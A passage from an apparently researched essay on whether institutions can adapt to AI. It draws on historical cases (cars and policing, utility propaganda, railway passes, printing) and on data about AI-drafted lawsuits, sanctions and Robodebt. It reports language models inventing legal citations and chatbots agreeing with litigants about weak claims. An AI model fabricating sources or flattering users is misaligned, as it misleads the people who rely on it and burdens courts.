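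Many police chiefs said traffic wasn't their job. Vollmer wanted a separate agency for it, but he saw that nobody would pay for one, so the work went to the police. Cities enlarged their forces and many states created state police, whose duties spread beyond traffic in the 1930s and 1940s, according to Wykstra's (2020) review of Seo's *Policing the Open Road* (2019).

The law of searches changed too. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained illegal goods, in this case bootleg whiskey. In *Cops and Cars*, Maclin (2019) concludes that the ruling effectively freed police from needing a judge's approval to search a car, and that most justices still see drivers'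 rights much as their predecessors did in 1925. Since almost every driver broke some traffic rule, an officer could nearly always find a reason to stop one. Seo compares this to a general warrant, the kind of unlimited permission to search that the amendment was meant to prevent.

Cars changed the police without automating any of their work. Driving turned millions of law-abiding people into regular minor offenders, and the police became larger and more powerful to deal with them. Chatbots affect courts in much the same way, by changing what people outside the institution do and so changing its workload.

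Legislatures responded to dangerous driving within a few years, but courts took decades to respond to how those measures had changed policing. In 1966 Charles Reich, a Yale law professor whom officers had often stopped while he was driving, published an article against such stops. The Supreme Court cited the article in 1972, when it struck down a vagrancy law that let police arrest almost anyone. In 1979 the Court ruled that police generally can't stop a driver just to check a licence, but in 1996 it let them use a real traffic offence as a pretext for investigating something else. The Yale Law Journal reports that in 2017 a federal appeals judge, David Hamilton, cited Seo in a dissent arguing that pretextual stops had gone too far.

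Prohibition also contributed, by giving police a reason to search cars just as car ownership was spreading. A review on the history site Bunk points out that American police controlled the movements of Black people and immigrants long before anyone drove, and suggests that cars partly reinforced an old practice.

### Electricity, newspapers and schools

The companies that sold electricity were hard to govern, partly because they set out to influence the people who would have to do it.

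In the 1920s, Americans argued over whether towns or private companies should own power plants. The National Electric Light Association, a trade group, campaigned for private ownership. According to DeSmog (2023), it represented more than 500 of the largest private utilities, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway rank its campaign among the largest propaganda efforts in American history.

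Much of the campaign was secret. Nye's *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication* describes a news agency in the Northwest that the association supported. Local editors printed its articles as ordinary news, often without knowing where they came from. In one year, 52 newspapers in Louisiana and Mississippi carried more than 4,500 column inches of the association's material. In New England and Missouri, more than a tenth of the material appeared as editorials or as letters from prominent citizens, and publicity staff had written many of the letters. Some of the material was false, such as statistics that made town-owned power plants look worse than they were. Utilities spent more than $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927.

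Utilities also tried to reach future voters. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* describes how a utility might get a paragraph changed in a widely used textbook or send a cheque to a teacher who praised private ownership.

The campaign worked mainly through information, but the utilities also had leverage. The *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1929) describes evidence that the utilities, or people close to them, had bought substantial stakes in newspapers. The utilities had also helped create their own regulators. Reason (1986), a libertarian magazine, reports that the utility executive Samuel Insull wanted his industry to lead the fight for state regulation so that it could make allies of the politicians who would appoint the regulators. By 1912 utilities were the main supporters of state commissions.

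In 1928 the Senate ordered an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices. Several progressive senators had wanted to hold the hearings in the Senate because they doubted the FTC could do the job. The FTC reports in its own history of the inquiry that its work largely overcame their doubts. Commissioner Edgar McCulloch personally conducted the hearings until he died in 1933.

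Electric Bond & Share, one of the largest holding companies, refused to give the FTC's investigators its expense ledgers. In July 1929 a judge upheld the FTC's power to issue subpoenas but ruled that it had not yet shown it was entitled to the ledgers. The FTC asked Congress for clearer powers and continued the investigation. By September 1935 it had collected about 48,000 pages of testimony and 6,400 exhibits, according to the FTC report for that year.

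The press also helped expose the propaganda it had printed. In May 1931 the *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines about ties between utilities and newspapers. After Senator George Norris charged that "Power-Trust money" financed Ira Copley's newspapers, Copley travelled to Washington to give the FTC a statement. *Time* remarked in "Power & the Press, cont" that such ties had gone out of fashion.

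The inquiry helped to bring about the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which put holding companies under federal supervision and forced many of the most complicated ones to break up. The Act passed roughly 15 years after the campaign began, and it owed a lot to two misfortunes, the crash of 1929 and the collapse of Insull's companies in 1932. These had cost many small investors their savings, which probably turned more people against the utilities than any report did. The Act also dealt more with the companies' finances than with their publicity, and Harry Truman was still complaining as president that power companies spent millions of dollars to make public power look like a socialist plot.

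### Free travel for judges and legislators

While the utilities often hid their influence from the editors and readers they wanted to persuade, railways could simply offer legislators and judges free travel. Parsons (1906), in *The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, quotes a railway's reply to an Illinois legislator who had asked for an annual pass. The railway reminded him that he had voted against its wishes after getting his last one, and asked why it should favour him again. Parsons also tells of a judge whose pass failed to arrive after he ruled against a railway. He asked for the pass and got it, but after he ruled against the company again, a conductor confiscated it in front of other passengers.

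Laws against railway passes could give railways more power over legislators. Joseph Folk, the governor of Missouri, told Parsons that a legislator who accepted a pass had broken the law, so the railway could threaten to publish the pass number if he didn't cooperate.

Officials could also put pressure on the railways. A. B. Stickney, a railway president, described another president who refused the county sheriff a free pass. When Stickney later visited that president's offices, the superintendent, freight agent and general manager were all away because the sheriff had put them on a jury for about two weeks.

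Parsons was a reformer who favoured public ownership, and he names nobody in several of his best stories. But Stickney, whose own company gave out passes, was just as blunt about the law. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned unfair preferences and created a commission to enforce the ban. According to Stickney, the congressmen who passed the law, the president who signed it, state governors, and many judges, editors and professors all ignored it.

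The Hepburn Act of 1906 banned free railway passes for almost everyone except railway employees, after the states had fought the pass system for more than thirty years. It also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission's decisions the force of law and let it set maximum rates (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2016). Citizendium's *Hepburn Act* records that the commission's staff grew from 104 in 1890 to 527 in 1909, so it could enforce more of its decisions.

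Legislators voted for both Acts despite holding railway passes, partly because other businesses wanted the railways restrained. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* traces the 1887 Act to an 1876 bill that a congressman introduced for independent oil producers in Pennsylvania, who resented the secret discounts that railways gave their larger rival, Standard Oil. The Mises Institute is hostile to most regulation, and Strub notes that historians disagree widely about where railway regulation came from. But it is easy to understand why the oil producers would want to end their rival's discounts, whether or not they cared about honest government.

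### The telegraph and the printing press

Newspapers should have noticed the dangers of a telegraph monopoly, but many of them helped sustain it. Western Union absorbed its last large rivals in 1866. The Associated Press (AP), a group of newspapers that shared reports, used Western Union's wires on favourable terms and in return did not use competing lines. Newspapers outside the AP struggled to get distant news at an affordable price, and members could often stop local competitors from joining. Editors who depended on both organisations had little reason to campaign against either. In the disputed presidential election of 1876, the AP's agent in the Midwest was a close friend of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, and Democrats accused Western Union of passing their telegrams to his side.

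The telegraph therefore affected journalism through both leverage and information, and the government responded very slowly. For decades Congress considered a telegraph run by the Post Office but never built one. In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the AP had to serve newspapers without discrimination, and the AP avoided the ruling by reorganising in New York. Congress put interstate telegraph companies under the railway commission in 1910. The AP kept its power to shut out competitors until 1945, when the Supreme Court held that its rules broke antitrust law. The case arose after the AP refused to admit a new newspaper, the *Chicago Sun*. By 1945 telephones, radio and rival news agencies had weakened both organisations.

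Printing is the only one of the five cases in which a machine took over some of an institution's own work. Monks and other scribes had copied Europe's books by hand. In the 1450s the Church was an early buyer of printed indulgences, certificates that reduced the punishment for sins. Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, and by a common estimate printers sold 300,000 copies of his writings within about three years. Many people who had learned their religion from a priest could now read arguments against what priests taught.

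In 1515 the Church ordered that bishops approve books before anyone printed them, and in 1559 it issued a list of forbidden books. It also used the press itself, to give priests in many countries the same catechism and prayers. These measures count as adaptations because they reduced what the Church saw as the harms of printing, but they didn't restore its old authority. In England the Crown gave a London guild control over printing in 1557, and the government licensed books, with interruptions, until Parliament let the system lapse in 1695. By then printing had helped to create a public that followed politics in pamphlets and newspapers, and that would later argue about railways and electricity.

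### What remains of the contrast

Earlier technologies also acted on institutions, so this does not set AI apart. That helps the optimist, because electricity and cars, like print, are then evidence about whether institutions keep their capacity (*h* in the earlier equation). In all five cases, institutions came under pressure but kept enough capacity to respond eventually.

Five cases are limited evidence, though. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few trials, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. If American policing and the sixteenth-century Church are counted as failures to adapt, three successes remain, which gives 4/7, or about 57%. The rule also assumes that AI is one more trial of the same kind, which is doubtful for three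 reasons.

People still did the judging, voting and reporting in all five cases. Presses replaced scribes, but people still decided what a passage of scripture meant. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about calculators, which do arithmetic while a person decides which sums are worth doing. They expect AI to do the work and also decide what work is worth doing.

A person under pressure can still refuse, as the Soviet officers did in 1991. The judge in Parsons's story liked his free travel but still ruled against the railway twice. A government that replaced its officials with obedient AI systems would lose people who can refuse, as well as people like McCulloch, who spent his last years questioning one of the country's most powerful industries.

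The size of this difference will depend on how much work organisations hand over to AI. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that bureaucracies will keep their people, AI will resemble the five older cases more than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

AI also reaches many institutions at once, as railway passes once did. By Stickney's account, the passes reached Congress, the courts, the press, universities and the higher clergy. But a pass influenced all its holders in much the same way, by giving them a reason to be friendly to the railways. AI can change an institution's staffing, information and bargaining position together. And because a few companies supply the leading models, a flaw in one model could mislead a regulator, the reporter who covers the regulator and the judge who reviews its decisions.

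Finally, AI may change institutions faster than earlier technologies did. The responses to the five earlier technologies took between about 15 years and well over a century. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert needs years of training, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that copying software doesn't ensure that an organisation will use it well. That may be true of both the regulator and the company it regulates, but the company usually has more money and fewer procedures, so it may well learn to use AI well first.

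### Are the causes of past adaptation still in place?

An analogy with the past supports a prediction only if whatever caused the earlier outcomes is still in place. Suppose a town has survived five floods because volunteers filled sandbags each time. Its chances of surviving a sixth depend less on how closely that flood resembles the earlier ones than on whether the volunteers still live there.

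Four causes recur in these cases, though not in every one:

| | Independent investigators | Rival interests | Voters | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | State and federal inquiries | Farmers and small shippers | Wanted fairer rates | Exposed abuses, though many editors held passes |
| Electricity | The FTC | Supporters of town-owned power | Angry after the crash | Printed the propaganda, then exposed it |
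| Telegraph | Congressional committees | Newspapers outside the AP | Many wanted a public telegraph | Divided by AP membership |
| Cars | Judges and civil-liberties lawyers | Almost none | Mostly wanted safe roads | Occasional stories |
| Printing | None | Rival rulers, churches and printers | Almost none | Grew out of printing itself |

Railways and electricity had all four causes and led to the clearest legislation. Where some causes were missing or weak, the response was slower or less complete. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is roughly what one would expect.

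AI plausibly affects all four. The FTC's inquiry depended on accountants who could read a holding company's books and lawyers who could question its executives. AI could help their successors search 48,000 pages of testimony in an afternoon. But an agency that had stopped training accountants might not know which ledger to demand, the issue Electric Bond & Share fought hardest over.

Voters keep their votes, but AI may change what they know. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it could also reduce how far a government has to respect election results. The press is more directly exposed, because a language model can write disguised advertising for almost nothing. The utilities needed a news agency, a publicity staff and willing local citizens to fill newspapers with such articles and letters. AI companies, which also spend heavily on politics, could use language models this way, and so could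 others.

Rival interests look the most durable. A business losing money to a competitor has a reason to complain whatever software it uses. The newspapers suing AI companies over the use of their articles have this motive, as the Pennsylvania oil producers did. It would weaken only if the newspapers came to depend on the companies they are suing, as many editors depended on Western Union.

But some of the damage AI could do to institutions would give no business a reason to complain. No company lost money when an officer pulled Charles Reich over, which may be one reason the courts took so long to act. If a benefits office's caseworkers have forgotten how to check a claim, their mistakes could also go uncorrected for a long time. The people the office wrongly turns away are poor and scattered, and no competing office would gain by exposing the mistakes.

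## Can courts keep up when AI makes lawsuits cheap to write?

A person wrongly turned away by a benefits office can sometimes sue, even if no reporter or competitor takes an interest. The complaint has to explain why the court can hear the case, which law the defendant broke and what facts support the claim, and a chatbot can draft all of that in minutes.

AI saves the person writing a lawsuit far more time than it saves the judge, because someone at the court still has to check the citations, hear the other side and decide. When a complaint comes from someone without a lawyer, American federal judges must also look past technical mistakes for a valid claim, so a rambling forty-page complaint can take longer to read than a lawyer's ten-page one. Agencies that invite public comments on proposed rules face a similar imbalance.

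In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped taking submissions. Shah and Levy point out that a magazine can hire more editors. Only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, which it last did on a large scale in 1990, and federal courts can't simply stop accepting cases.

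### A queue with one judge

A standard model of queues helps explain why a modest rise in filings can cause a large backlog. Suppose cases reach a single judge at random, an average of *f* a year, and the judge can finish an average of *c* a year. If *f* is less than *c*, the average number of pending cases, including the one the judge is working on, is *f*/(*c* − *f*).

| Filings a year | Capacity a year | Average cases pending |
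|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 4 |
| 90 | 100 | 9 |
| 95 | 100 | 19 |
| 90 | 112.5 | 4 |

Filings rise by an eighth between the first row and the second, but the number of pending cases more than doubles. Five more filings a year double it again. This happens because cases arrive unevenly and some take far longer than others. A judge with a fifth of her time free soon catches up after a bad month, while a judge with a twentieth free may still be behind when the next one comes. At 100 filings a year, the backlog would keep growing.

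In the last row, capacity has risen by an eighth, the same proportion as filings, and the number pending is back to 4. So more lawsuits don't have to lengthen the queue, as long as capacity keeps pace.

Capacity here means the number of cases a court can finish, so it falls if each case takes more work. Suppose filings rise from 80 to 90 and each case also takes a tenth longer. Capacity drops from 100 to about 90.9, and the average number of pending cases rises to 99, whereas either change alone would have kept it below ten.

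The model assumes that one judge handles every case, that the time a case takes varies in a particular way, that nobody settles or gives up while waiting, and that a long queue doesn't discourage anyone from suing. It also gives long-run averages, which a court might take years to reach. Real courts break all these assumptions. For example, judges share cases and put urgent ones first, and some plaintiffs lose patience. The figures are not forecasts for any actual court, but a small increase in cases does lengthen waits much more at a court near its limit than at one with time to spare.

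### Heavier cases, but no slower

Shah and Levy examined 4.5 million federal civil cases and 46 million docket entries, the dated records of each motion, order and hearing. Pro se cases averaged about 23,200 a year up to fiscal year 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal year 2025, when they made up 16.8% of filings.

The average case also generated more entries. The number rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in pro se cases and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where the parties had lawyers, which suggests that lawyers are writing more too. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted this kind of arms race. The total entries per court from pro se cases in their first 180 days also rose steeply. They have averaged 64% above the pre-ChatGPT level since late 2022, with a peak of 158% in the second quarter of 2025.

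Yet pro se cases did not take longer. About the same share finished within 180 days as before the pandemic. Of the cases that finished in that time, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and the parties settled 23%, up from 20%.

This is a puzzle if one takes the queue model literally. By fiscal year 2025, all federal civil filings, with and without lawyers, had risen about 14% above their earlier average. For a court that used to run at 80% of its capacity, the model predicts that such a rise would more than double the average length of a case. Perhaps the courts had more spare capacity than that. Much of a lawsuit's length also comes from the time the parties get to reply, so a busier judge may not delay it much. Or judges and their staff may be giving each case less attention, which would be the most worrying explanation and would not be visible in data on how long cases last.

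A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about outcomes. It analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement about the share is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

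Cohen-Sasson then examined the text of 12,842 pro se complaints in two large categories, one of them civil rights. He flagged complaints that read as if AI had written them, with sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that chatbots favour. Among complaints not on standard court forms, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints also won slightly less often, but only 47 of those cases ended in a clear judgment for either side, far too few to show a difference.

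These findings don't contradict Shah and Levy's, because Shah and Levy compared pro se cases before and after ChatGPT, whereas Cohen-Sasson compared two groups of recent complaints. The gap he found may also partly reflect how the cases were selected. His figures include only finished cases, and dismissals tend to come early. AI use grew throughout the period, so the flagged complaints are newer on average, and a suit filed in the summer of 2025 could be included only if it ended quickly. Cohen-Sasson warns that unfinished cases could distort the results. His test is also more likely to catch people who paste in a chatbot's text unchanged than people who edit it, and those who don't edit may bring weaker cases.

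### Did AI cause the rise?

Neither study proves that AI caused the rise in pro se filings, because ChatGPT became available everywhere at once and left no group of courts without it for comparison. Shah and Levy rely instead on the pattern of the rise. The pro se share was fairly flat for almost two decades and then rose. In all but six states, there were more pro se filings in fiscal year 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account, while areas such as patent law hardly changed. Cohen-Sasson found no significant jump when ChatGPT was released, but a steady climb of about three percentage points a year afterwards, as one would expect if people gradually discovered what a chatbot could do for them.

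Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies also cut back on enforcing consumer protection and civil rights in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes a similar point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Pro se filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession, for reasons unrelated to AI.

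The debt explanation doesn't fit the data well. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up in court as defendants, but the number of federal defendants without lawyers fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled. Hardship should also have led more people to ask for a waiver of the filing fee, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The retreat of the federal agencies may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but pro se filings were already more than a third above their old average in fiscal year 2024, before that retreat began. AI is probably a major cause of the rise, but nobody knows how many of the extra lawsuits it caused.

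Researchers can look for AI in complaints, though this is difficult. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown response overlooks that their sample included complaints by lawyers. The sample probably had too few complaints from people without lawyers, because it came from a public archive of documents that attorneys, journalists and researchers happen to upload.

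Estimates of how many complaints are written with AI can depend heavily on the detector's settings. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how it was set. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard wording, which gives detectors fewer clues, and companies may not have trained their detectors on legal documents.

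The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on nearly a thousand filings they could be sure were written by AI, because judges had caught them citing decisions that didn't exist. They then estimated the share of new complaints that looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the increase was steepest among people without lawyers, from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These figures exclude debt collection cases.

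The Stanford result matters because state courts handle nearly all American cases, and it suggests that Shah and Levy's 18% is too low for people without lawyers. Their detector had a tiny false-alarm rate, so it is more likely to have missed AI text than to have flagged human writing by mistake. But a count of AI-written complaints can't show how many people sued because of AI, since someone who would have sued anyway may now ask a chatbot instead of visiting a library. To separate the two groups, a legal-aid office that has to turn people away could offer a random half of them an AI drafting tool, then compare how many in each half filed a lawsuit and how those cases ended.

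### A burden and a benefit

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He told Law360 Pulse that none of the roughly 80 lawyers and legal organisations he approached would take the case. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI in early 2025. Without it, he might never have reached a judge. In August 2026, they partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits thrown out.

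James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants in Ohio, told the same publication about a less successful case. A woman suing one of his firm's clients filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believed she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

In Shah and Levy's data, the number of pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and the number that judges dismissed rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were roughly 2.5 extra dismissals for each extra settlement, compared with about three dismissals per settlement before, so by this measure the new cases are no weaker than the old ones. But a settlement doesn't always mean the claim was good. A company may pay a small sum to get rid of a weak claim, and it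 has more reason to do so if the plaintiff can produce motions for almost nothing.

The growth in filings widens access to justice for plaintiffs with sound claims. It also burdens defendants who have to answer more documents and anyone else whose case is waiting for the same judge.

Cohen-Sasson calls the gain "access to drafting", because a polished complaint does not guarantee a remedy. He thinks AI has removed two filters. The effort of writing a complaint used to discourage people with doubtful claims, and a lawyer would have told them that the case was weak, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them. He also argues that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that more lawsuits will produce more wins if win rates hold steady.

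Some judges also find it useful when litigants use AI. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, can often follow an argument more easily when a litigant writes it with AI, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. That would save her time on each case, even if the number of cases goes up.

The benefit may not have reached the people who needed it most. Plaintiffs new to Cohen-Sasson's sample filed 79% of the flagged complaints and 70% of the others, so habitual litigants don't account for the growth in AI-written complaints. But the falling share of fee waivers suggests that the newcomers are not especially poor. In Social Security cases, where people challenge decisions about their benefits, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points. Companies can also file more cheaply, which could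 add to the courts' burden. The Georgetown response warns that debt collectors could use AI to sue in bulk and win by default when the people they sue don't answer.

### Invented cases and real penalties

Language models sometimes make up legal decisions, complete with names, dates and page numbers. Inventing one takes no effort, but a judge or an opponent may need several minutes to establish that it doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases in which courts have caught people relying on AI's errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the tally at about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By April 2026 it had passed 1,200, about 800 of them American, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

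Courts have responded with warnings and penalties. In British Columbia in 2024, Justice David Masuhara made a lawyer pay part of the other side's costs because she had relied on two cases that ChatGPT had invented. He called relying on invented cases an abuse of process that could lead to a miscarriage of justice. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700.

Penalties have not stopped people from filing fabricated citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 filings that contain them, and the number rose every year, although many people had expected sanctions or better models to reduce it. Sanctions may still have some effect, since the number of people drafting with AI also grew and the share who get caught may have fallen. But some judges are reluctant to impose heavy penalties. A judge in Los Angeles fined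 a lawyer for the insurance company State Farm $999.99 for citing invented cases. A $1,000 fine would have had to be reported to the California bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

Other courts have written rules. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that since June 2026 Connecticut has required lawyers and pro se litigants to verify anything AI produces for a filing, and that its judges threaten to end the case of anyone who doesn't. Florida's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule the same month, requiring both groups to certify that their citations exist and are accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Rules like these don't add judges or stop anyone from filing. They sensibly make the people who saved money by writing with AI check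 the results, but this is easier for a lawyer than for a tenant with no access to a legal database.

Software might do some of the checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a simple database search can reveal a case that doesn't exist, or a reference that leads to a different case from the one named. Finding out whether a brief misrepresents a real case requires reading the decision. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs, after inserting errors into them. The best result they highlight came from GPT-5, now an old model, which found 84% of the errors. But its combined accuracy score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms, and a clerk would have had to check every warning. Newer models may do much better, and this seems one of the easier ways to save judges' time.

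Relying on punishment takes up more of the courts' scarce reading time. In September 2026 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised a family lawyer, Jaclyn Soroka, for what it called "AI slop". Its judges warned that courts can "drown in a flood of filings", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*. Soroka denied using AI to write court documents. When the court gave her a chance to explain herself, she sent in 82 pages, which somebody had to read whoever wrote them. The judges then referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, according to Colliander (2026) in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”*.

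### Turning people away

Two months later the same Florida court went further. It prohibited a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction from filing anything more in his case on his own behalf, after he had allegedly flooded a trial court with documents, many of them written with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Rationing access to the court is easy to defend in an extreme case like this, where one man was taking up time that other people needed. The experience of scientific publishing suggests that it is a much less promising answer to the general rise in filings.

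The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators complained of thin papers on narrow subjects. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and called the limit a stopgap. *Times Higher Education* reported that October submissions rose to 42,152, a record at the time.

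One month isn't much evidence, and the total might have been even higher without the cap. But the result makes sense, because a limit of two affects only people who would have submitted three or more. If most of the growth comes from many scientists who each send one extra paper, the cap has little effect, and co-authors can also get around it by taking turns to submit. Courts seem to have the same problem, since so many of the AI-flagged complaints came from first-time plaintiffs. Banning repeat filers would stop the worst abuse but leave most of the increase in place.

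A court could limit lawsuits more broadly by raising its filing fee, which is $405 for a federal civil case. That would restore some of the deterrent that AI removed, but it would select plaintiffs by wealth rather than by the strength of their claims. A strict limit on the length of complaints and motions seems better because it wouldn't exclude people who can't pay, and chatbots are good at shortening text. Some cases need long documents, so judges would have to allow exceptions and spend some time reading the requests for them.

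### Judges with AI of their own

Only a few of the possible responses add capacity. Congress could create more judgeships. Courts could send simple cases to specialised staff or to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges. Shah and Levy also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. The cheapest option is to let existing judges use AI. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have tried it at least once. Some state judges, who can face over 100 cases in a morning, are experimenting with it to manage their lists. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that found courts using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks.

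To estimate roughly how much help judges need, suppose a judge spends half her time on each case on reading and research, and half on hearings and the decision. To raise her capacity from 100 cases to 112.5, as in the last row of the table, she has to spend a ninth less time on each case. AI could achieve that by cutting the time for reading and research by 22%, which seems quite achievable. But suppose each file has also grown by 38%, as the number of entries in pro se cases did, and that reading grows in proportion. AI would then have to cut her time per page by about 44% to reach the same capacity. Even if reading took no time, she could at most double her original output, unless she also handed over part of the deciding.

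The courts can probably keep up for a while if they adopt AI nearly as fast as the people who file with them. That is a demanding condition, because anyone can start using a chatbot immediately, whereas a court has to buy, test and approve its tools first. Cohen-Sasson calls this *asymmetric adaptation*. Kapoor and Narayanan find slow diffusion reassuring, but it doesn't help when the slow adopter is the institution that has to respond. However, the federal courts have so far handled a large increase in filings without visible delay. Judges and academics also published a guide in September 2026 to using AI in handling cases, according to Law360 Pulse's *How Judges Can Face 'Fear Of The Unknown' In Using AI*.

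Extra capacity helps only if judges still decide cases well. Hartzog and Silbey would say that a litigant is entitled to a judge's own reasons. A judge who relied on AI summaries could also miss an unusual fact, just as an agency could miss an unusual public comment. The court's figures would show only that she was deciding cases faster.

Busy judges made mistakes of this kind before they had AI. Many let the winning side's lawyer draft the orders they sign. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* recounts a Georgia divorce case in which a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that apparently did not exist. An appeals court threw the order out in 2025, but only because the wife had appealed and its judges had time to look up the citations.

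## Does automating official work make errors harder to correct?

An appeals court reviewed the Georgia divorce order, but few official decisions get that kind of review. Benefits offices, tax authorities and licensing departments make millions of decisions a year, and when they get one wrong, the person affected usually has to persuade somebody in the same office to look again. Automation can remove the employee who would do that, but it can also prevent some mistakes. Its effect depends a lot on what the office automates and who can still overrule the software.

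### Discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. They have more cases than they have time for, and the rules never cover everything, so they decide for themselves whom to believe and when to bend a rule. This freedom is called *discretion*, and Lipsky argued that the choices officials make with it add up to the policy people actually experience.

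Discretion can be very unfair. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at the immigration court in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

But discretion also helps reveal errors. A caseworker who has to refuse an obviously deserving claim can ask her supervisor whether the rule is wrong. Differences between officials' decisions help too. Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims a year, and one of them misreads a rule. She may get hundreds of claims wrong, but her results will differ from her colleagues', and an auditor who compares them can find the mistake. If software that misreads the rule in the same way decides all 100,000 claims, the auditor has no other decisions to compare them with.

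Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this kind of automation in their 2002 paper, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Their examples included Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials first worked through forms on a screen, and later the software decided ordinary cases by itself. Discretion moved from those officials to the people who designed the system and turned the law into code, few of whom ever met a student or a driver.

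### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays people according to what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office records their income for the whole year. When the two records seemed to disagree, staff used to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for every fortnight.

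Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. The software would average her A$26,000 over the whole year, which would put her income at A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits. The agency would then demand money back unless she could find old payslips to prove that figure wrong.

The agency had made about 20,000 of these inquiries a year, and by late 2016 it was starting up to 20,000 a week. In a 2021 judgment on a settlement with the victims, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

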